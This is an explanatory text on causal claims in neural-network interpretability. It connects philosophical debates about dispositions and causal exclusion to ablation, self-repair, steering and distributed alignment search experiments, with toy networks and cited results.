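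Stephen Mumford identifies only particular instances of a disposition with structures. The fragility of a particular crystal is that crystal's structure, and the fragility of a particular eggshell is a different structure, so nothing follows about fragility in general. Elizabeth Prior objected that it is unclear what an "instance" is if one instance can belong to two different properties.

McKitrick raises a further difficulty with an example adapted from Stephen Yablo. A crude scale signals when a package weighs more than 20 pounds, and someone puts a 21-pound package on it. Suppose that the package's weighing over 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21 pounds. By the same reasoning, its weighing under 30 pounds is also that instance, so its weighing under 30 pounds set off the signal. But a 10-pound package also weighs under 30 pounds and would not set it off. Treating the instances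 as identical therefore does not tell us which property to look for in the next case, and we usually want to know the cause so that we can look for it again.

Prior and Jackson took a functionalist view, on which a disposition is a second-order property, that of having some property that plays the right causal role. McKitrick illustrates such properties with a drinks machine described by Ned Block, which charges ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins. In its first state, a ten-cent coin buys a drink, while a five-cent coin only moves the machine to its second state. In the second state, another five-cent coin buys a drink and returns the machine to the first. Being in the first state just means having some mechanism that responds this way, and the mechanism could be made of metal gears or wooden levers.

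The functionalist view explains how very different objects can share a disposition. However, the gears or levers seem to do all the causing, so the second-order property seems to cause nothing. Prior and Jackson accepted this consequence, while critics such as Mumford treat it as a reason to reject the view.

On a fourth view, some dispositions are bare, meaning they have no ground distinct from themselves. McKitrick argues that such dispositions are possible, and that a bare disposition could be its own ground and so cause its manifestation. George Molnar and Mumford argue that physics provides actual examples. Electrons have charge and spin, but experiments have found no parts inside them whose properties could ground these dispositions.

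Neil Williams replies that this rules out only a ground in the electron's parts. The electron as a whole might also have a property that is not a disposition. Physicists would not have described it, because they learn about particles by bombarding them and seeing how they react.

This disagreement is part of a larger one about whether the basic properties of things are dispositions. Categoricalists hold that they are not, and that every disposition therefore needs some other property as its ground. Dispositionalists hold that basic properties consist in what they dispose things to do. The exclusion argument does not depend on which side is right, because both can agree that the structure of the glass grounds its fragility.

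### Does one sufficient cause exclude another?

The exclusion principle has implausible results for ordinary properties. In his 1992 article *Mental Causation*, Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees something scarlet and pecks. The scarlet colour was sufficient for the peck, so the principle implies that redness did not cause it, even though the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson.

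Yablo concluded that redness is the better candidate because a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what the effect required and leave out details that made no difference. By the same standard, a glass's fragility may be a better candidate for the cause of its breaking than the exact arrangement of its molecules, since the glass would also have broken with many other arrangements.

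Which property is proportional depends on how we describe the effect. If the pigeon pecked harder at brighter shades, redness would explain why it pecked, but only scarlet would explain how hard. Proportionality also doesn't guarantee an informative explanation, since a drug's "dormitive virtue" is also proportional to sleep.

McKitrick rejects the exclusion principle without choosing a single best cause. Suppose a bull charges at a cape. The cape reflects light in a particular way, which makes it a precise shade of crimson, and therefore crimson, red and coloured. Each property entails the next. The exclusion principle would allow only one of them to be a cause of the charge, and it is unclear how to decide which one. McKitrick likewise holds that the package's weighing 21 pounds and its weighing over 20 pounds can both be causes of the signal.

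Jonathan Schaffer questions the assumption that effects rarely have more than one sufficient cause. When a large round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock may have been enough to break it, and such cases are common. A disposition and its ground are not exactly like the two halves, because half a rock could hit the window alone, whereas fragility cannot be present without some structure that makes the glass fragile. But this difference makes the double causation less suspicious. As McKitrick argues, the worry about coincidence concerns separate events, such as two rocks that happen to arrive together. A disposition and its ground are properties of the same object in the same event, so there is no coincidence to explain.

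Someone who still thinks that dispositions cause nothing needs a test of causation that they fail. McKitrick considers three possible tests, none of which is strict enough by itself:

| A property is a cause if... | Case that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| it belongs in a causal explanation of the effect | A boy has a white baseball and a soft yellow ball. "He threw the white one" explains the broken window, but whiteness did not break it. |
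| the effect would not have happened without it | Heat conducted along a rod sets off a bomb. The rod's electrical conductivity always rises with its thermal conductivity, so it passes the test too. |
| it belongs to a smallest set of properties that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature | A refrigerator is such that it cools if it hums, and it hums. These two facts guarantee cooling, but the hum does not cool the food. |

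Dispositions pass all three tests, but this does not prove that they are causes, because properties that cause nothing can also pass. Opponents therefore need a stricter test that excludes dispositions but keeps ordinary causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKitrick later surveyed such tests, in 2005, and found no clear reason in the most plausible ones to call dispositions causally irrelevant.

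### Changing a property together with its ground

The rod resembles the three-unit network on natural inputs, where a and b always agree. An intervention can separate a and b in the network, so interventionists may seem to have the stricter test that the debate needs. But Baumgartner argued in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that Woodward's definition supports exclusion.

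Let H be a higher-level property, G its ground and E an effect of G. Nothing can change H without changing G, just as nobody can turn a scarlet cape blue without changing its shade. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. H causes E only if an intervention on H with respect to E is possible.
2. Such an intervention must not affect E by a route that avoids H, and must not be correlated with causes of E on other routes.
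3. Anything that changes H also changes G, which affects E by a route that avoids H.
4. So no intervention on H is possible, and H does not cause E.

Holding G fixed does not help, because H then cannot change. Baumgartner points out that this argument needs a weaker assumption than the traditional argument does, because G only has to be one of the causes of E and need not be sufficient for it.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a preprint of a paper published in 2015, replies that exclusion arguments are wrong about what an experimenter should hold fixed. If H cannot vary independently of G, a good experiment would not control for G as a rival cause. On this view, a cause need not make a difference beyond the one its ground makes.

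Weslake changes the definition to reflect this answer. Two variables can appear in the same causal model only if someone could in principle set them independently. The requirement that an intervention on H avoid other routes to the effect then applies only within models that contain H. Since G cannot appear in those models, its connection with H no longer disqualifies the intervention.

One reason to accept this change is that, without it, variables tied together by definition, like the artificial one about apples and painkillers, would rule out every intervention. Another is that scientists do not normally control for the grounds of the properties they study. Weslake does not claim that such arguments are decisive. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Alexander Gebharter's argument that the mathematical theory of causal Bayesian networks, on which interventionism relies,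 supports exclusion after all.

Even with the change, a higher-level property is not a cause merely because its ground is one. Changing the property must still change the effect. It must also be clear how the property is changed, as the research on total cholesterol showed.

Weslake raises a harder problem about properties that depend partly on an object's surroundings. Suppose G and some outside facts together determine H, while G alone is sufficient for E. Because the outside facts can change, H can vary while G stays fixed, so both can appear in one model. In that model, changing H makes no difference to E. But in a model that omits G and holds the outside facts fixed, changing H requires a change in G, and E may change too. Interventionists can therefore still call H a cause, because their definition requires only one suitable model. Weslake thinks the need for this response exposes a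 weakness in interventionism.

Labels for features may have the same problem. Suppose that two communities use the word "green" for different colours but produce exactly the same text. Two networks trained in the same way on this text could be identical. On many theories of meaning, their "green" features would represent different colours, yet the networks would give the same output for every input because their weights are the same. Given the vector and the weights, what the feature represents makes no further difference to the output, but this does not make the label false or useless.

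### Crediting a feature or its activations

A feature is related to a network's internal state much as red is related to scarlet. The state determines the feature's value, but many states can share that value. An experimenter therefore can't change the feature while holding every activation fixed, but can hold fixed whatever can vary independently of the feature, such as the components of the state perpendicular to its direction. The inability to hold every activation fixed doesn't show that features cause nothing. If it did, single units would cause nothing either, because nobody can change a number in a computer's memory while holding fixed the physical state that stores it.

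Proportionality suggests a way to decide whether to call a feature or the whole state the cause of an output. A researcher can hold the feature's value constant, vary the rest of the state and see whether the output changes. In the three-unit network, the states (1, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 0) both have b = 1, and both give an output of 2. Calling the whole first state the cause would include the value of a, which made no difference.

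The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 does less well. Its value is √2 in both (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), but the outputs are 2 and 0. To see why, let f = (a + b)/√2 be the value along v, and let g = (a − b)/√2 be the value along a perpendicular direction. When c = 0,

y = 2b = √2(f − g)

On natural inputs, a equals b, so g is zero and f predicts the output perfectly. Changing f while holding g fixed also changes the output, so f is a cause. But the output depends just as much on g, so a report that credits f alone is incomplete. The single number b includes the contributions of both.

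This advantage of b depends on c being zero. The state (1, 1, 1) also has b = 1, but its output is 6 because c is no longer zero. A researcher can explain natural runs with b alone, since c is always zero in them, but has to include c to explain edited runs as well. In a large model, nobody can try every combination of the remaining activations, so researchers who claim that one feature was enough should report which of the others they varied and by how much.

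### When a disposition reports a cause

A model can be disposed to refuse harmful requests even when it is not processing any text. A refusal feature has no value then, so an active feature cannot be the ground of the disposition. By the 1982 definition, the ground is the arrangement of weights that computes the feature from a harmful request and makes later layers respond to it. The active feature is a step between the trigger and the manifestation, like b = 1 in the three-unit network when the input is +1.

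So "the model is disposed to refuse" and "this feature made the model refuse" are different claims, and whether the first reports a cause depends on the view of dispositions behind it:

| View | What "this model is disposed to refuse" implies about causes |
|---|---|
| Identity of types (Armstrong) | It picks out the responsible arrangement of weights by its effect, without describing it. |
| Identity of instances (Mumford) | The disposition in this model is its own arrangement of weights, and another model's may be different. |
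| Second-order property (Prior and Jackson) | Some arrangement of weights would produce refusals, and that arrangement is the cause. |
| Bare disposition | The disposition may be a cause, with no further ground to find. |

The last view fits a trained network poorly, even if it suits electrons, because a researcher can trace any refusal to the request and the weights. On either identity view, the statement refers to a cause but doesn't explain how it works. On the second-order view, the statement implies that a cause exists. Someone who accepts the second-order view but, like McKitrick, rejects exclusion can add that the disposition is also a cause.

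The second-order reading requires the fewest assumptions from someone who has only observed a model's behaviour. A thousand refusals are good evidence that something in the model produces them, but they do not show which feature does so or whether it is the same one each time. If two models refuse the same requests, finding the responsible feature in one does not show that the other's refusals have the same cause.

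## What removing and inserting a feature each show

A researcher can test whether a candidate feature makes a model refuse by removing it from runs in which the model refuses, or by inserting it into runs in which the model complies. Removal tests whether the feature is necessary, meaning that the model would not have refused without it. Insertion tests whether the feature is sufficient, meaning that adding it makes the model refuse with the rest of the state unchanged.

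A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose one network outputs "true" only when features p and q are both present, and another outputs "true" when at least one is present.

| Network | Remove p when both are present | Insert p when both are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | "true" becomes "false" | stays "false" |
| Needs either | stays "true" | "false" becomes "true" |

These results also depend on what else is present in the network. In the network that needs both p and q, inserting p is enough to produce the behaviour if q is already present. A claim that a feature is sufficient should therefore state what else was present.

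Neither test shows that a model uses the feature in ordinary runs. In the three-unit network (y = 2b + 4c), for example, setting c to 1 raises the output by 4, although c is always 0 in ordinary runs. In the network where either feature is enough, p can help produce an output that would have been the same without it. To show ordinary use, a researcher also needs evidence that the feature is active on natural inputs and that its activity reaches the output through routes that work in unedited runs.

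### What to put in place of a removed feature

Removing a feature from a network's state means replacing its value, because later layers will use whatever value is there. The result therefore depends on the replacement value. Suppose a feature is f = 5 + x, where x is +1 or −1 equally often, and the output is y = f − 5, so y equals x on natural inputs.

| Value given to f | y when x = +1 | y when x = −1 | Average squared change in y |
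|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | −5 | −5 | 26 |
| Its average, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its value on a random input, 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 2 |

Setting f to zero erases the information about x but also forces the output to −5, far outside its normal range of −1 to 1. Replacing f with its average erases the same information and leaves the output in the middle of that range. Resampling f always gives a value the network could have produced, but half the time it is the original value, and otherwise it is the opposite one.

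Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. In the example, deletion accounts for 1 of the 26 units of damage from zero ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 25.

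Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

Here L measures the difference between two outputs. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the expected damage from the best of them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds the best constant by starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

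The average is the optimal constant for f, but it isn't always optimal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the values of two units always lie on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, a pair of values the units never take.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as average ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their definitions, most of the damage measured with the older methods was therefore spoofing. One drawback of optimal ablation is that the constant may be a value the component never outputs. The method measures how well the model could perform without the component's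 information, not how the model behaves when the component takes some other natural value.

How researchers remove a feature can decide a study's conclusion. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a chess model to do part of its reasoning in vectors that it feeds back to itself instead of writing words. Replacing these vectors with one fixed vector, or adding noise of matching size, left the model's performance unchanged, and removing their positions from the sequence reduced it slightly. But when Kshirsagar set the vectors to zero, the share of legal moves fell from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 9% after it. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the model depended heavily on what the vectors contained. The other edits suggest that the contents hardly mattered as long as they were not zeros.

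Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between the feature's values on the two inputs, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original value, then replacing the feature with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between the pair, and −1 inserts the partner's value. In the example, m is 5. For x = +1, f is 6 and the partner's value is 4, so Δ = −2 and zero ablation gives λ = −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. For x = −1, Δ = 2 and zero ablation gives λ = +5, which makes the signal five times as strong without reversing it.

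### Redundant features and the causes of one answer

A better replacement value does not help if another feature can do the same job. Suppose that b₁ = b₂ = x and y = 2 sign(b₁ + b₂), where sign gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With x = +1, the edits give:

| Edit | b₁ + b₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| b₁ = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b₂ = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b₁ = b₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
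| b₁ = −1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, but removing both eliminates it. Zero is each unit's average here and also its optimal constant, so all three methods would lead to the wrong conclusion that neither unit matters. Patching in the value from the opposite input does change the output, because −1 counteracts the other unit, while 0 leaves it to act alone.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a death caused by two simultaneous bullets is another example. A simple counterfactual test implies that neither bullet killed the victim, because removing only one would not have changed the outcome. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model, so Mueller recommends also injecting high values into inactive components.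 Measuring the output on a continuous scale helps only partly, since a second cause may add little once the first has pushed a later unit close to its maximum.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still has some effect. Researchers have instead found preemption, where one cause acts and a backup would have acted if the first had not. In Ned Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.

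Preemption matters most when the question is whether a feature caused one particular answer. Testing a component after disabling the alternatives would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause, because it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. *The Hydra Effect* suggests Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality as a possible guide. One of its tests removes a candidate cause while holding other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle stays intact, so the test identifies her throw as the cause.

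In the two-unit network, removing b₁ while holding b₂ at 1 leaves y at 2. y changes only when we remove both units, so the pair caused the output and each unit was part of the cause. The statement "b₁ had no effect on this answer" is true if it means that removing b₁ alone would not change the answer, but false if it means that b₁ played no part.

### Self-repair

After part of a language model is removed, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* studied self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating an attention layer lowered the score of the model's preferred answer, but later layers partly restored it. A later attention layer contributed more to the score, and late MLP layers that normally lower it did so less. This compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers,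 where it restored about 70% of the loss.

Single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, show the same pattern less consistently. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads in models from several families, mostly using a million tokens of ordinary text. They compared how much each head directly added to the score of the correct next token with how far the score fell without the head. Self-repair is the difference, so if a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The models partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose when a head was removed.

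Perhaps 30% of the apparent self-repair came from the rescaling step before the final scores, where the model divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the state makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. On the tokens where one head of a small model mattered most, this happened 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced by resampling, and every time when it was set to zero. The amount of apparent self-repair therefore depends partly on what replaces the head's output.

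The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three heads that mainly write the correct name in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The margin between the correct name's score and the other name's fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

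Gong and colleagues used this to search for backup heads. They measured the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. In the network with b₁ and b₂, the effect of removing b₂ grows from 0 to 2 once b₁ is gone, while the effect of removing an irrelevant unit stays at 0. Their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they replaced the main heads in this test with sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the search did not just find heads that respond to any disturbance.

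They then removed the main heads while freezing the backups at their values from the intact run, which is the kind of test that actual causality requires. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been supplying part of the answer. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Over twelve tests on four mechanisms, the rank correlation between the growth score and measured repair was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12.

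Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. Suppose that p = x, r = −0.5p, s = x and y = p + r + s. With x = +1, y is 1.5. Removing p also sets r to 0, so y falls to 1. The direct contribution of p was 1, but removing it lowers y by only 0.5. Both before and after the edit, r subtracts half of whatever p adds, though it may seem to have repaired half the loss.

A single ablation cannot distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on, but a series of doses can. As the dose increases, a counterweight's contribution should change along a straight line, whereas a backup's should stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they varied the dose on the one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different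 from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, accounting for 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a fixed opposition that an ablation releases. It may not cover every case, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words about truth, in a single task. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same rule. That fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups, as a group, already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads. On either account, the drop after an ablation correctly measures what the model loses overall but underestimates what the component contributed while present.

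### Steering and dose-response

Insertion usually means steering. In a dose-response experiment, the researcher steers at several strengths, positive and negative, and records the behaviour at each. Reporting the added vector's length as a fraction of the state's typical length makes the strengths easier to compare across layers and models.

A smooth curve shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. Steering along the inactive unit c would give a perfect dose-response curve, twice as steep as the curve for b. Even so, a dose-response experiment with the right controls can rule out several other explanations.

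Any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of equal length. These can also change the model's behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. At the two highest of six strengths, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction had a much larger effect. At the highest strength, it put the measure 33.9 points above the random direction's result, or 24.9 points below it with the sign reversed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect at moderate strengths, but one of them partly broke down the model's refusals when the added vector was longer than the state itself.

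Random directions of equal length are also a lenient control. Shafran and Geva found that models respond strongly to only a small share of directions, so most random ones will do little. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) added two stricter controls. One computes a direction from the same examples after shuffling their labels. The other uses directions that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real one does. Across four models and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, the real directions had much larger effects than all three kinds of control.

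Steering can also change a behaviour by damaging the model in general. Raj chose steering strengths that should lower accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set limit, then tested them on new questions. The share of strengths that both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit was 37.5% for a limit of 1 percentage point, 72.7% for 3 points and 76.8% for 5 points. Some of the strengths that passed still harmed abilities the benchmarks did not cover, so testing a few unrelated tasks gives limited assurance that the model is undamaged.

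Fluency needs a separate check because a model can stop flattering people simply by producing nonsense. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) repeated its analysis on coherent responses only. The shifts kept the same sign, and those from steering along random directions stayed near zero. But the coherence threshold was chosen after the results were known. Filtering for coherence also discards the responses that steering disturbed most, so the remaining steered and unsteered responses may no longer come from comparable prompts.

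Adding and subtracting a direction should have opposite effects if the behaviour has room to both increase and decrease. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found that adding one direction made Gemma-2-9B use more analogies, raising an analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting the same direction lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41 on different prompts that naturally bring out analogies. Such prompts suit the subtraction test because a model that uses few analogies to begin with cannot show much of a decrease.

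### Steering emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. An emotion's vector is the average internal state over its stories minus the average across all the emotions. To remove unrelated variation, they also took out the main directions along which the state varies on emotionally neutral text.

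They then listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose one from every possible pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the type of rating used for chess players. Without steering, when the model read about an activity, the activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's Elo score at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

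For the causal test, the researchers steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone as a control. The added vector was half as long as the average state. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had no preference between two activities before steering, it would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

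The best evidence comes from steering with 35 emotion vectors at the same strength and comparing the effects. Across the vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had tracked preferences in ordinary runs. The vectors served as controls for one another, because general disruption would not raise some scores and lower others in the order that unsteered runs had predicted. The result also links insertion to natural activity, which steering along an inactive unit like c cannot do.

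It gives less support to the individual labels. If all 35 vectors contain different amounts of one direction for "good" or "bad", that direction could produce the whole pattern, and "blissful" would be too specific a name for what changed the model's choices. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds a reason for caution about the labels, because it found that averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reproduce the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded from such stories. That criticism does not apply to the steering results, so they are the main evidence that these vectors affect behaviour. They do not show that removing the vectors would change the model's preferences.

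### Averages and single inputs

Suppose steering raises a behaviour measure by 4 points on half the prompts, has no effect on 30% and lowers it by 5 points on 20%. The average effect is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = +1. A 1-point rise on every prompt would give the same average, but "this feature increases the behaviour" would then be true of all the prompts instead of only half.

Opposite effects can also cancel completely. If y = xf and x is +1 or −1 equally often, adding 1 to f raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half. The average change is zero, although every output changed. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in experiments where models chose between actions labelled with letters. Large steering doses could push a model towards one letter, regardless of the action it labelled. Because the labels were swapped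 on half of the prompts, a standard precaution, the pushes cancelled and looked like no effect. The study therefore removed the letter-promoting component from the steering direction.

Ablations also affect inputs unevenly because the dose on Ahmad and colleagues' scale is 2(m − v)/Δ, which is largest for inputs whose feature value barely differs from their partner's. If the average value v is 0.5 below a pair's midpoint m and the pair differs by Δ = 0.2, average ablation gives a dose of 2 × 0.5/0.2 = 5. Average ablation can therefore be neutral across the dataset while strongly amplifying or reversing the signal on particular inputs.

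A researcher can avoid these problems by running every input both with and without the edit and recording each effect separately. Rushing and Nanda did this for single heads on 5,000 tokens. For some heads, the effect of self-repair seemed consistent on average but varied widely between tokens. For others, what the head added had no clear relation to how much was lost when it was removed. When the model samples text, both runs must use the same random numbers, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' method.

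A useful report would give the median change and the shares of inputs for which the output moved in the predicted direction, moved the other way, or did not move. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment on wagers, the average rose but the median change was zero, so at least half of the matched prompts showed no increase. If the inputs that respond have something in common, the researcher should limit the causal claim to inputs of that kind and test that limit on new inputs.

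### Four patterns of results

Removal and insertion together can give four patterns. Each supports a different claim and has rival explanations that further experiments can test.

| Removal | Insertion | What the pattern supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The output depends on the feature, but only together with other features | The replacement value did the damage, or the insertion used the wrong layer, direction or dose |
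| Fails | Works | The model responds to the feature, but has a substitute or does not normally activate it | The edit acts through a route that ordinary runs do not use |
| Works | Works | The output depends on the feature and responds to it, on the inputs tested | Both edits also change something else |
| Fails | Fails | The feature has no effect under the conditions tested | Another feature is redundant with it, and the dose was too small |

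If removal works and insertion fails, the researcher should first repeat the removal, replacing the feature's value with an average, resampled or optimal one. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations of truth features would show dependence only if the replacement did not itself shift the answers. The insertion may have failed for reasons unrelated to sufficiency. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering towards a fact in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, although a probe with hidden layers could usually recover the fact there. Steering worked in late layers, where the model's output matrix could decode the fact directly. If insertion still fails at a suitable layer, the next step is to add the other features that the behaviour may need, as q is needed alongside p.

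When insertion works but removal fails, the most useful evidence is whether the feature is active in natural runs. If it is, it isn't a unit like c, and the researcher can look for a substitute by removing other components along with the feature or by freezing later components at their original values.

If both edits work, and natural variation in the feature predicts the behaviour, that is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction. It does not show that the label is correct or that the feature is a single unit. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes both tests, although half of it is the irrelevant unit a. Training a direction to produce the desired output can also inflate its effect.

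The result is weakest when neither edit changes the output. In the network with b₁ and b₂, setting b₁ to zero or lowering it by 0.5 leaves the output at 2 when x = +1, even though the two units together determine the output. Removing both units or lowering b₁ by 2 would reveal this.

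## When the effect belongs to the intervention and not to the model

An edit can make a model give the answer a hypothesis predicts, but through a route the model never uses in ordinary runs. The experiment then seems to support the hypothesis, although the edit itself created the effect. This is easy to notice when a researcher steers along a unit that is always inactive, like c in the three-unit network. It is harder to notice with patching, because every value in a patch comes from an ordinary run.

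### How DAS trains and scores a direction

The risk is greatest when researchers search for an edit that works, as they do with distributed alignment search (DAS). They start with a hypothesis about a variable inside the model, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. For each pair of inputs, a target and a source, the hypothesis predicts how the model would answer the target if this variable took its value from the source. To train one direction v of length 1, DAS repeats four steps:

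1. Run the model on both inputs, and record the target's state h and the source's state s at one layer.
2. Replace the target's value along v with the source's, which gives the state h + (v·s − v·h)v.
3. Let the remaining layers compute from this state, and read off the probability p of the predicted answer.
4. Adjust v slightly to lower −log p, without changing the model.

(Maps more flexible than a direction or a rotation can fit almost any algorithm to a network, which is a separate problem.)

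The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, explain that a score of 100% means the hypothesis correctly describes the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. This claim covers only patched runs, and neither the training nor the score takes account of how the model reached the answer.

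### A patch that switches on a silent unit

The three-unit network (a = b = x, c = 0, y = 2b + 4c) shows how a perfect score can mislead. Take x = −1 as the target, x = +1 as the source and v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 as the direction. The source's value along v is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v:

(−1, −1, 0) + √2 · (1, 0, 1)/√2 = (0, −1, 1)

The output is now 2·(−1) + 4·1 = 2, the same as for x = +1. Patching the other way changes the output from 2 to −2, so this direction scores 100%. But the output does not depend on a, and c is 0 on every natural input.

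| Patch from x = +1 into x = −1 | State | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| a | (1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| c | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| Both a and c | (1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | 2 |
| b | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |

Patching units a and c together has no effect, yet patching a single direction that combines them reverses the output. The two inputs differ along this direction because of a. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which switches on c, and c affects the output. Makelov and colleagues, who devised the original version of this network, call unit a causally disconnected and unit c dormant.

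They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands something over, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had traced part of this ability to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

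Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the model's full state after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the gap between the right and wrong names' scores each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Patch | Gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
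| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the full state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole full state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP behaves like a and c, and b is the route that bypasses it. The MLP has 3,072 units, but its output weights turn them into only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 perpendicular directions have no effect on the rest of the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in the space of these ineffective changes, the direction lost most of its effect. The direction in the full state kept nearly all of its effect in a comparable test.

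The MLP direction still had an effect on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it was not just the result of memorising examples. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, there was a direction with an even larger effect, so a layer does not need to have learned anything for such a direction to exist.

They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. The MLP's units usually vary with the signal that bypasses it, which provides a direction like a. Its output weights can usually produce the same signal, which provides a direction like c.

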